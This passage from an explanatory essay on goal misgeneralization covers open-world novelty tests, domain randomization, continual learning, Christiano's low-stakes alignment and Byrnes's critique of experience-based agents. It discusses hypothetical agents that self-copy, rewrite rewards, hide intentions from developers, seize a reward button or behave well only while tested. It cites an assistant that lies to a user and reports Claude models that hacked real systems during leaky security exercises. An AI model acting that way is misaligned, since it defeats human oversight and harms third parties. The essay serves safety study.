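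They tested this on scripted paths in a 20×20 grid. When a path went efficiently to the target's former location, the calculated probability that it came from a goal-seeking agent was 99.99%. When a path wandered mostly at random, the probability was about 7%. The method separates clear cases, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

A rougher test is to put new obstacles in the agent's way. If the agent finds a new route to the same wrong place, it can reasonably be described as having a wrong goal. If it just fails, it more likely relied on a misleading feature. The same agent can have both problems. The agents that found yellow lines by their green values used a misleading feature to decide where to go, but their ability to get there was unaffected. In Pong, the misleading feature helped the agents hit the ball, so losing the feature damaged that skill.

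## What makes a world open and whether wider training can cover it

In the experiments with moved coins and cheese, researchers decided what to change and when. Most places where people might use an agent keep changing without anyone deciding it. Designers could train the agent on so much variety that it meets nothing new in deployment, but whether this can work depends on what kinds of new situations an open world contains.

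### Size, chance and hidden cards

An environment is closed if its designers can write down rules that generate everything the agent will encounter, every action it can take and every effect of those actions. It is open if the agent keeps encountering situations, objects, other agents and side effects that nobody listed in advance.

By this definition, a game can be huge and still closed. A page of rules generates every legal position in Go. Chance and hidden information don't make a game open either. A designer can list all 36 ways two dice can land, with their probabilities. A poker player who holds two cards can't see an opponent's two, but they must be one of the 1,225 possible pairs from the other 50 cards.

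Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) make a similar distinction in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. In the games researchers usually study, variety comes only from chance and other players' decisions, while the game itself stays fixed. An open world also has structural novelty, such as a new kind of object or a new rule.

Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) use the term more broadly in *Introduction to open-world AI*, for any sudden change that lies outside an agent's training data or its designers' assumptions and makes it perform worse. They count the ring attacks on Go programs as an example. This definition makes sense for an engineer who needs an agent to recover whatever the cause. But it would make Go an open world whenever KataGo meets a strange enough opponent, and the term would no longer distinguish a board game from a city.

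Changing a rule once doesn't make a game open. Holder and colleagues list possible changes to chess, such as a rule that pushes every piece forward one square every three turns. Chess with this rule is a different closed game, and designers who knew about the rule could train a new program to play it. They couldn't do this if the rules kept changing and nobody knew the changes in advance.

### Tests in which the rules change midway

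Langley (2019) frames this difficulty as a research problem in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*. An agent starts with enough expertise to perform acceptably. Its environment then changes suddenly and without warning, and the agent has to work out from limited experience when the change happened and how to revise what it knows. Langley considers ordinary reinforcement learning impractical for physical agents that have no simulator, because it needs millions of repeated runs.

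DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a programme of such tests from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built agents and six other teams evaluated them. Holder and colleagues explain that the agency separated the two groups because researchers can't really be caught off guard by surprises they invented themselves.

Newness matters only when it changes what an agent should do. One of the test games was Monopoly, in which a player must own every property of a colour before building houses on any of them. On the US board, Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two blue properties. Kejriwal and Thomas describe what happens if Boardwalk turns lime green, a colour no other property has. The owner of either property can then build on it without owning the other. If both properties turn lime green, the board looks just as unfamiliar, but the best strategy is the same as before.

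In each trial, the agent plays normal games until the evaluators introduce a change at a moment it can't predict. They then compare it with a baseline agent that has no means of adapting. One of the scores is

NRP = (agent's performance after the change) / (baseline's performance before it)

If the baseline won 60% of its games before the change and the adaptive agent wins 45% after it, the score is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Another score is the adaptive agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the change. If the baseline now wins 20% of its games, that share is 45 / 65, or about 0.69.

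The planning agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) won 76.48% of its ordinary Monopoly games against three baseline agents, while the next best team's agent won 63.61%. It also got the best result after most kinds of change, but not after the hardest changes that added new classes of object. Holder and colleagues report that agents across the programme sometimes coped with a change without noticing it, because their methods didn't depend on the detail that had changed.

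These scores measure an agent's performance but not its goals. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) describes a Monopoly board on which half the properties become five to ten times as expensive. An agent trained at the old prices would soon go bankrupt. It might be misjudging what it can afford, or it might have learned to value owning property for its own sake. Its win rate would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to check whether the agent kept buying skilfully after it had learned that buying leads to bankruptcy.

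Invented changes also only roughly approximate real ones. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) criticizes existing test environments for agents that keep learning because their shifts are unnatural. *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?* (Xu, 2024) separates partially open worlds from fully open ones and warns that partially open ones can shift attention towards skills for one problem. A simulator with a few hundred prepared changes to Monopoly is presumably only partially open, because someone wrote the list of changes, even if the agent's designers never saw it.

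### Where new situations come from

Some changes happen without the agent causing them. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) gives the example of a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest, where a spider's web might tangle a rotor, a large bird might attack the drone, or fog might hide the ground. In chess, the pieces stay put until someone moves them. Only the opponent can change independently of the program, and may play an opening it has never faced.

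An agent also changes its surroundings by acting in them. The shield-collecting agent created an unfamiliar situation by destroying all the monsters. After a month of delivering parcels at eight every morning, a robot might find that residents leave their doors open for it and that their dogs wait in the corridor. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) write in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* that an intelligent agent should take into account that others may behave differently in response to what it does. In chess, every move changes the board, but the next game starts from the usual position. A program's past play can affect later games only through an opponent who has studied it, as the attackers studied KataGo.

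Finally, the agent may gain abilities it lacked in training. Langley's list of environmental changes includes changes to the agent's own abilities, such as a new jumping action. Suppose an upgrade lets the delivery robot open doors. If it learned to take the shortest route to the customer, it may now cut through strangers' flats, which training never discouraged because every door was shut.

This can't happen within chess, because a program with more time to think may find better moves but still has to choose from the same legal moves. It did happen when researchers gave language-model agents access to the computer running the game, and some of them tampered with it.

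New abilities seem the most troublesome of these changes for the question of goals. Webs and fog mostly make a task harder, so they are likely to cause failures of skill. A new ability lets the agent reach more outcomes, including some that score well on the proxy but that the designers don't want. The proxy and the intended goal may have agreed in training only because the agent couldn't reach any outcome where they differed.

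### A world bigger than the agent

An agent might never run out of new situations, even if nothing around it changed. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the underlying idea, which they call the big world hypothesis, in a 2024 paper. The summary of an earlier talk by Javed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) describes it as the hypothesis that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent then can't represent the best policy or value function, even with unlimited data.

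Suppose the delivery robot can remember only 10,000 of a city's million addresses. It will have to forget old districts as it learns new ones, and a forgotten district is new to it again. The shift between what it knows and what it encounters is therefore permanent, even if the city never changes.

Building a bigger robot may not solve this problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports one of Javed and Sutton's reasons, which is that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in more detail, so it has more to represent. Another reason is that the agent is part of the world. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that an agent's exact model of its environment would have to contain an exact model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the whole agent.

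*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises this idea. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can carry out any computation, so in principle a patch of cells could run a learning agent. Any such patch is finite, so the agent occupies only part of the grid. The paper proves that this agent is in the same position as one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states.

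They also conclude that an agent in this setting does worse if it stops learning, but that conclusion depends on the objective they give it. They reward the agent for what they call interactivity, meaning behaviour that keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's own past. An agent can score well only by constantly seeking new things to learn, and it makes its own experience shift by changing its policy. Many useful tasks don't require this. For example, a thermostat doesn't need to keep learning, even though it is vastly smaller than the world.

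A big world is also not necessarily an open one. Go is closed, but it is far too big for AlphaZero's network to represent exactly, and KataGo lost games involving rings of stones because its network had learned only an approximation. Size explains why an agent will always make some mistakes, but it doesn't by itself explain why an agent would skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Size may make a proxy more likely, because an agent with limited capacity needs less of it to store "go to the blue tile" than to store how to recognize a customer. This is a conjecture, though it fits the expectation of Langosco and colleagues that proxies are often easier to learn.

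### A robot hand that trained on variety

Designers who can't list every situation can still try to train on a wide range of them. Robotics is a good test of this approach because robots usually train in simulators, which never match reality exactly. The standard method is domain randomization, which randomly varies features of the simulator such as friction or lighting, in the hope that reality will look like one more variation.

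Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this at OpenAI. Their method starts with a single simulated environment and widens the range of variation as the agent improves. They measured its effect on a simpler task than the cube, in which a humanoid hand turns a block to a requested orientation, then to another, until it drops the block, runs out of time or succeeds 50 times in a row. These are the average numbers of successes, from 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand:

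| Variation in training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, widest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy trained on hand-chosen ranges performed very well in simulation but barely worked on the real hand. The fairest comparison is with the "large" automatic policy, which trained for the same time with the same settings and did about five times as well on the robot. The two widest versions also trained for longer and with more computing power, so their results can't be credited to variety alone.

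The robot hand also shows how quickly manually chosen variety in training goes out of date. A policy from OpenAI's previous project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its simulator.

The network that estimated the cube's position from camera images benefited even more from randomization. Without it, the network's error in judging the cube's orientation was about 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With it, the errors were about 7° and 8°, so a test in simulation alone would have favoured the network trained without randomization.

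This is strong evidence that variety in training can protect an agent's skill, even against differences that nobody modelled. Akkaya and colleagues did not model every difference between the simulated hand and the real one, but widely varying the features they did model made the policy less sensitive to the rest. They also found signs that the policy used its memory to adjust to the particular hand it was controlling, without any change to its parameters.

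The robot hand's performance is much weaker evidence about goals, because the hand receives its goal as an input, an orientation to reach. For the Rubik's cube, existing software works out the whole solution and gives the hand one turn at a time. Dropping a block is a capability failure. If the hand skillfully turned the block to the wrong orientation until time ran out, that might suggest a problem with its goal, but the count of successes would not distinguish this from clumsiness.

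### A racing drone that trained on a replica

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that moved from simulation to reality by nearly the opposite method. The researchers first trained Swift in a simulator, then flew it on the real track and recorded how its sensor readings and movements differed from the simulated ones. They added those differences to the simulator and trained Swift further. Swift raced three human champions on a 75-metre lap through seven square gates and won 15 of 25 races.

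Kaufmann and colleagues note that board games let a program train in "an exact replica of the testing conditions", and they made the simulator for their racing drone, Swift, as close to such a replica as they could. The contest was fair, because the human pilots had a week to practise on the same track. But Swift's success is better evidence for training in conditions that match the test than for training in varied ones. Its vision system relies on the track looking as it did in training, and they warn that a change of lighting could make it fail.

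Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from hitting the opponent, and two from being slower. Hitting a gate is a failure of skill, but the collisions with opponents are harder to classify. Swift earned reward for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. The reward had no term for the other drone, and Swift had no information about it. Swift flew to minimize its expected time whether it was comfortably ahead or far behind, whereas a human with a clear lead could slow down to avoid a crash. The designers wanted Swift to win races but rewarded it for flying fast, so some of these losses may be due to mild reward misspecification.

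The races couldn't have revealed goal misgeneralization because Swift flew only one track, where "pass the gates in order" and "follow this particular loop through the air" require the same flying. To tell the two goals apart, someone would have to rearrange the gates, give Swift an accurate new map, and see whether it still flew the old loop at full speed. If it hit things instead, the problem would be its skill rather than its goal.

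### Whether variety can fix the goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored every agent in their maze experiments under both the intended goal and the proxy, so they could distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. The agents that failed after ordinary training still scored well by the proxy, whereas an agent that merely lacked skill would have scored badly by both. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the one maze game where they report trying it.

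Every level these agents trained on had a new layout, but most of this variety was the wrong kind. Suppose the parcel company trains its robot on a million floors with different walls, lighting and furniture, but the customer always stands on the blue tile. This variety wouldn't correct a robot that seeks the tile instead of the customer, but placing the customer on a random tile each time would.

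The best argument for variety is that the company wouldn't have to know its robot had learned to seek the blue tile. Placing customers at random also works against "go to the far corner", "go to the third door" and every other proxy based on where customers stand. Designers only have to vary the features that might accidentally go along with the goal, as the coin's position did in CoinRun, without foreseeing each situation or proxy.

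But designers can only vary what they think of varying. If every simulated customer holds a phone, the robot can learn to "go to the person with the phone", and randomizing the floors won't correct that. The robot would then pass every test in the simulator but ignore a real customer whose hands are empty. Someone could add phones to the list of things to vary, but the people who write the list miss the same things as the people who built the simulator. Automatic methods only partly avoid this problem. The one Akkaya and colleagues used decides how widely to vary a feature, but only if the simulator already contains it.

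Including a situation in training may also not be enough, because a situation that is rare in training has little effect there and may be common in deployment. Training on the levels with the highest regret is meant to correct this, but it still needs a correct reward in those levels, which is harder to provide outside a maze. A reward is most likely to be wrong in rare and strange cases, because nobody was thinking of them when they wrote it. For example, if the robot's reward comes from customer ratings, a simulator has to predict how people would rate a robot that took a shortcut through their neighbour's flat.

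A more optimistic view is that simulators will eventually leave nothing out. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that AI models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, a rich enough range of simulated worlds might converge on the process that generates the real one, and an agent trained in them would need no further training to work in reality.

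Such a simulator would make deployment the same game as training again, so this approach still relies on the two being the same. The simulator would also have to include how people respond to the robot once it is deployed, and what the robot could do after upgrades that nobody has designed yet. Better simulators can plausibly deal with more and more of the spiders' webs and fog, but it is much less clear how they would deal with abilities that don't exist when training ends.

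For cases where no available training level separates the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to research on agents that ask an expert for help in situations that seem unfamiliar. But the agent has to recognize that it needs help, and a customer standing two tiles left of the usual place may not seem unfamiliar.

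## Whether continued learning in deployment can correct a wrong goal

The agents that ran past the moved coin and the moved cheese had finished learning before researchers changed their games. If the mouse had kept learning, it would have received no reward for going to the corner, and training would probably have eventually pushed it towards the cheese. An agent that keeps training in deployment learns from the situations it meets there, so its designers don't have to simulate them all beforehand.

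Continued learning in deployment comes close to making training and deployment the same game again, but the agent has to act in a new situation before it can learn from it, so its training always lags a little behind. Continued learning can make up for this if the lag is short and the agent's mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

### The case for agents that keep learning

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of experience instead of short episodes, and to keep using what they learn for months or years. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of an expert's opinion of whether an action looks promising. Silver and Sutton expect such agents to be safer in three ways.

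An agent that keeps learning can notice changes, such as broken hardware or a pandemic that alters how people live, and could adjust to them, while a fixed system may go on as before. Silver and Sutton think it may matter even more that the agent could recognize when its behaviour causes people concern or distress, and then behave differently.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that could use this ability. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it learns to arrange Alice's social life by booking restaurants, where she likes to meet friends. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant has learned the goal of booking restaurants, so it falsely assures her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. If it kept learning from Alice's complaints, it would have a good chance of losing this goal. But if Alice believed the lie, she might not complain.

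The reward can also change. In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a user sets a broad goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns it into a reward by combining signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination. If the agent pushes the user to walk to exhaustion, the network can give steps less weight and sleep more. This would help with faulty rewards like that of the CoastRunners boat.

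Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to the thought experiment of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. People would show concern long before that point, and the reward could change in response. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. They concede that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

The last advantage is that physical experience takes time. Even if an AI designs a new drug, the trials can't finish overnight. Silver and Sutton think such delays may slow AI self-improvement. That would give people more time to react, but the same delays also slow correction. If a drug starts to harm patients after five years, a reward based on their health can't reflect the harm any sooner. An agent that works through software may also do a lot of damage without waiting for any physical process.

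Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their approach also increases some risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods leave people fewer opportunities to step in, and agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They therefore claim only that the ability to correct these agents may offset part of the added danger.

### When mistakes are cheap enough to learn from

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) describes conditions under which constant retraining would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and only its average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the AI faces new kinds of situations, it may behave badly at first, but retraining on the new data corrects it soon enough that it does little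 harm in total.

Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. T is the number of decisions the AI makes, ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions that pass before the AI can train on a given one. The target is to keep the AI's total shortfall, compared with an aligned AI, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

Suppose a delivery robot makes a million deliveries worth 1 each. A bad decision loses at most one delivery, and the robot can learn from each delivery within ten more. If the constant is 1, the shortfall is at most 1 × 10 × √1,000,000 = 10,000, or 1% of the total. Over 10,000 deliveries, the limit is 1,000, or 10%, so the limit on the average loss per delivery shrinks as the robot gains experience. But suppose one bad decision could start a fire that destroys as much value as 1,000 deliveries create. The limit for a million deliveries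 is then 10 million, ten times the value of all the deliveries, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

The formula comes from comparing what happens if an aligned AI takes control at one decision with what happens if it takes control one decision later. The difference is the loss on that decision, so the total shortfall is the sum of the losses on single decisions. For convex learning problems, a standard training method keeps this sum within a constant multiple of √T. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects something similar to hold there, but offers a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

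The argument depends on three demanding conditions. The training objective has to be right, because retraining on a bad objective only makes an AI better at pursuing it. Retraining has to be faster than the build-up of harm. AI systems also have to be unable to seize resources from people quickly or corrupt their own training. Christiano doesn't claim that the real world meets these conditions. The essay aims to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing catastrophes, so that researchers can work on the first by itself.

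Even a low-stakes world could go badly wrong. Christiano imagines a society with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, a series of steps that each look harmless can still make things worse. Retraining wouldn't prevent this, because nobody would mark any of the steps as a mistake.

The conditions are easy to meet for the robot that delivers to the blue tile. When customers start to stand elsewhere, it leaves some parcels in the wrong place, gets no reward for them, and can learn from that the same night. The company loses a few parcels. Christiano's argument gives good reason to think that continued learning would fix a wrong goal of this kind.

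### An agent that cut down its own forest

Shah and colleagues tested continued learning in a case where mistakes were harder to undo. Their agent moves around a 10×10 grid that starts with ten trees, and it earns +1 for each tree it chops down. The researchers never reset the grid and the agent never stops learning, so there is no separate deployment phase.

New trees grow faster when more trees are standing. If n trees are left, and n is below ten, the probability that a new one appears is

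r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

where r_min was one in a million. With nine trees standing, the probability is about 29%, and with one tree it is about 9%. With none it drops to one in a million. The agent can't keep chopping faster than the trees grow back, so the best policy is to leave most of them standing.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid usually had all ten trees. As it became more skilful, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. Shah and colleagues measured how strongly the agent sought out trees on a scale where 0 means moving at random and 1 means chopping as greedily as possible. Around the time its reward peaked, the agent scored clearly above 0 even with only one to three trees left. It then cut down every tree in most copies of the grid, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time.

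With further learning, the agent came to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and its reward recovered. By the end it mostly avoided chopping until at least seven were standing, and the grid usually had six to nine trees. Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern in other runs. But when they set r_min to zero, the agent again cut down every tree, and it never recovered because nothing could grow back.

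The agent's own growing skill caused the change, which is one way new situations arise in an open world. While the agent was clumsy, chopping better always increased its reward, so its experience fitted both the goal "chop as fast as possible" and the intended goal of chopping sustainably. One could also say that the agent lacked foresight, since it had never seen an empty grid. The distinction matters little for correction, because either way the agent had to cut down the last tree to learn that the tree mattered.

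The agent also had the advantage of learning from 256 copies of the grid at once, which a real agent managing the only forest in a region wouldn't have. A new tree would appear about once every million steps on a single bare grid, but about once every 3,900 steps across 256 bare grids. The agent could also keep learning from copies that still had trees.

The experiment shows that continual learning isn't enough to keep an agent from ruining something. Whether the agent recovered depended on whether trees could grow back at all. Shah and colleagues chose the growth rates, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would cause such damage in practice.

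### When the correction comes after the act

Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for the kind of agents Silver and Sutton propose, responded to them in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will come from learning by experience, but argues that nobody yet knows how to make such agents care about people.

Byrnes argues that an agent that plans ahead can't use its reward to choose a plan, because the reward arrives only after it acts. Instead, it compares plans using its value function, whose estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, as KataGo's were about rings of stones. A clever agent also creates unfamiliar situations for itself, because an inventive plan is one it hasn't tried before.

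After the agent carries out a plan, the reward it receives corrects its value function for next time. This is good enough for most plans. But the agent might plan to copy itself to a computer its developers don't control, or to rewrite its own reward function. After either act, the reward may no longer be able to correct the agent.

Byrnes thinks the clearest example of a value function overruling a reward is the many people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be very rewarding, so in this sense they act against their brain's reward. Some people with an addiction even edit their own reward function by taking a medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. Most of us would call that wise. But if an AI agent protects its present goals from its future rewards, its developers can't correct it.

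Silver and Sutton's design might avoid some of these failures. They want agents to build a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions, including the reward. An agent with a good model could foresee that a plan would distress people and drop it without trying it. This is probably the best answer to the objection that correction comes too late. But it depends on predictions about situations the agent has never been in, and Byrnes expects those predictions to go wrong. The model's errors in familiar situations would be weak evidence about its errors in new ones.

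Byrnes also explains why wrong goals haven't prevented impressive results so far. Developers train an agent, see what it does, and if they don't like it, switch it off and change something. If a boat goes in circles, for example, they can alter the reward or remove the targets. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for quite a while, but it would stop working once an agent could anticipate its developers' intervention and plan around it. An agent that expects to be switched off might hide its intentions or make copies of itself.

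There might be warning signs first, such as an agent that tries to hide something and fails. Byrnes worries that developers would train away the visible behaviour, think they had fixed the problem and carry on. The problem would then persist without the behaviour that had revealed it.

These steps make a strong case that correction can fail, but they don't show that an agent will have a harmful goal in the first place. Byrnes makes a separate argument for that. He argues that people are mostly kind because their brains reward kindness for its own sake, and that language models are mostly kind because they imitate people. An agent whose reward is made up of heart rates and exam results has neither source of kindness. It may learn everything about what people want without caring whether they get it. Byrnes concludes that if such an agent seems nice, it is almost certainly pretending. That is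 more confident than the argument allows, because nobody has yet trained such an agent and checked. But its good behaviour would be weak evidence of kindness, since cooperating would also be the best way for an indifferent agent to get its reward.

### Adjusting the reward as problems appear

Silver and Sutton also propose making the reward adjustable, to catch faults in the reward itself. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that a system whose overall goal is human well-being would detect signs of distress as soon as it made too many paperclips, and would change course. He doesn't claim to have the answers, and says that this needs an enormous amount of research.

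Byrnes replies that each signal can be gamed. An agent can raise a fitness tracker's step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, or improve a user's Spanish exam results by bribing the examiner. If the reward depends on signs of distress and happiness, a powerful agent can force or manipulate people into showing the signs that earn reward. Alice's assistant did a mild version of this when it removed a complaint by lying.

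Byrnes also doubts that letting users change the mixture of signals would help. If the reward can combine 100 signals in any proportion, but a capable agent would do something terrible if it maximized any of these combinations, then no method for choosing among them can pick a good one.

This reply seems to overlook that users would only have to replace each combination before the agent took it too far, much as a driver stays on the road by continually adjusting the steering wheel. They wouldn't have to find one that stays safe when an agent pursues it without limit. This works as long as the agent's behaviour gets worse gradually, people notice, and the agent can't stop them from making the change. An agent that can stop them has a reason to, because switching to a different reward usually means doing worse by its current one. The disagreement about rewards is therefore also a disagreement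 about timing.

Byrnes considers limiting the damage by rewarding the agent only for near-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Such an agent would have less reason to gather power or prevent people from correcting it. But it couldn't plan for the long term, which is one of the main attractions of agents that learn from experience. Byrnes regretfully agrees with Silver and Sutton that truly general AI will probably need long-term goals.

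### Whether reward hacking would stop agents first

One reader suggests in the essay's comments that there is reason for optimism because agents in the real world might hack their rewards so much that they never become very capable. AlphaZero could become superhuman through pure reinforcement learning because its games gave it no way to hack the reward. A million AI researchers, by contrast, might produce papers that look good but don't work, and progress would stop until people understood how to specify rewards properly. In the reader's view, much of the alignment problem would therefore be solved before dangerous agents were possible.

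Byrnes answers with a reward button. A person tells the agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only after checking that the money is in the bank. The person doesn't need to know how the agent did it, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. An agent that hands over useless papers gets no reward. The agent would have to learn from very few rewards, but Byrnes expects any route to general AI to produce agents that can. The method stops working once the agent is able to seize the button.

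The reader objects that human checking is slow and removes most of the benefit of automation. Byrnes points out that the agent still does the whole job and the person only judges the result. They also disagree about whether the button could get agents to do alignment research. The reader thinks checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Byrnes thinks an agent rewarded this way would produce arguments that convince people, and notes that alignment researchers have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound.

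Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange about whether reward hacking would stop progress. Developers have a strong incentive to fix hacking that makes a product useless, but much less incentive to find hacking that nobody notices. For example, the specification gaming that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in language models hadn't stopped developers from making those models more capable.

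The reader and Byrnes come closest to agreeing on a hypothetical case in which an agent smarter than people could seize the button but hasn't done so for a year. The reader would be much more optimistic in that case. Byrnes agrees that it would be a good sign if the agent really could seize the button, but expects that most of the time it won't be able to. A year without incident would look the same from outside whether or not the agent could have seized the button.

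### What a simulation could show about Ineffable's agents

Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's company, is trying to build the kind of agent under dispute. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn reports was Europe's largest seed investment ever. Three of the senior researchers it has hired since then worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that could beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. Huang and Lin, whose firm, Sequoia Capital, has invested in the company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its agent will use no human data and will learn only from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They also name Silver and Sutton's paper as the company's guide.

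If the company keeps to this plan, its agents won't learn kindness by imitating human text. They will also have to learn from scratch to recognize human concern, and Silver and Sutton's first safety advantage depends on that ability.

Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that simulations will show how agents treat others, including lesser intelligences. If a strong agent exploits weaker ones in a simulation, its developers learn something important without anyone outside being harmed. They can also restore the simulated world from a saved copy, so they can study and train against even acts that would be irreversible in reality. Every decision inside a simulation is low-stakes in Christiano's sense, at least if the agent can't affect anything outside it.

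Good conduct is harder to interpret. Suppose strong agents in a simulation share food with weak ones. They may value the weak agents' welfare, or they may have learned that weak agents make useful trading partners, that other strong agents punish bullies, or that sharing earns reward. Any of these reasons would lead them to share as long as those conditions hold. The coin at the end of the level poses the same problem, because an agent seeking the coin behaves like one seeking the end of the level. Byrnes argues that an agent that cooperates in the 95% of situations where cooperating benefits it won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5%.

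The developers could learn more by changing the simulation, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. They could make the weak agents useless as partners, remove the punishment, and offer the strong agent a large gain at their expense. Without further training, the strong agent's first choice would reflect what it had already learned. If it still spared the weak agents, several selfish explanations would become much less likely. Repeating the test whenever the agent gained a new ability would help, since it may behave well only while it has no better option.

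A very capable agent might also recognize that it is being tested. Shah and colleagues describe a model with a bad goal that knows it will be shut down if it misbehaves, so during training it does exactly what a well-meaning model would do. More simulated tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two models unless the bad one failed to notice a test.

Finally, the weaker agents in a simulation stand in for people, and may not do it very well. Sutton and Javed think the world is too big for any simulator or agent, according to the overview of Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. If Sutton, who is Silver's co-author, is right, an agent will meet things outside the simulation that no test inside it contained. It will also keep changing after the tests end, so its behavior in the simulation would gradually become weaker evidence of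 how it will behave.

### How often a choice can't be undone

Silver and Sutton, Christiano, and Byrnes all expect that retraining can fix many errors, and none of them claims that a trained agent will have exactly the right goal. They differ, or would differ, on how often an agent in an open world will face an irreversible choice before its errors are corrected.

A rough calculation shows why the rate of irreversible choices matters. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 new situations offers an irreversible choice on which the agent's goal and the intended goal disagree, and that the agent always follows its own goal. The chance that it has made at least one such choice is about 10% after 1,000 new situations and 63% after 10,000. In a closed game the rate is zero, because each new game starts from a fresh board. This is another reason why the record of game agents is weak evidence about whether continued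 learning can correct a wrong goal in deployment.

The rate wouldn't stay constant, and it could plausibly rise or fall. Minor mistakes might teach the agent to avoid serious ones. A robot that upsets people by blocking doorways may learn to value their comfort in general, and then avoid worse things it has never tried. But learning may also be narrower. KataGo's successors trained on many ring positions and still lost to slightly different rings.

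If Byrnes is right, the rate would probably rise with the agent's ability. A weak agent comes across irreversible choices by accident, as the tree-chopping agent did. A strong planner with a wrong goal would look for them, because preventing correction protects its goal. Correction could then work for years and suddenly fail. Silver and Sutton expect trouble to build up slowly enough for people to see it, and in the paperclip example they assume that people will object in time and that the agent will respond. Their view is reasonable for agents that are at most about as capable as the people correcting them, but much less convincing for the superhuman agents that their paper predicts.

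Designers have some influence over the rate. In Christiano's formula, they can reduce the harm from the worst decision by withholding dangerous abilities, and shorten the delay by retraining more often. They can also arrange for a person to correct the agent before it acts. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many models that all fit the training experience and deferring to a person whenever the models disagree about what to do. A robot that had just gained the ability to open doors might then ask before it took its first shortcut through a stranger's flat. Requiring all the models to agree may make the robot ask so often that it is barely useful, and it still won't ask if all the models learned the same proxy.

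## When AI agents treated the real internet as an exercise

An agent with a wrong goal does little harm in a closed game because its actions don't affect anyone outside. But it can do real harm if the game is less closed than its designers think. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude language models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises that the company believed were sealed off from the internet.

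In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve secret information, called the flag. This harms nobody if the exercise is sealed, because the model can reach only machines set up for the exercise. Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses these exercises to measure how well the model can hack, so it turns off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

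Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, explains what went wrong. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The task and instructions were the same as in a sealed exercise, but the models were in an open world, where they could reach systems and people that nobody had listed in advance.

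### Seven runs that reached real systems

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it came across transcripts that this search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic says in its second report, on September 9, that the larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

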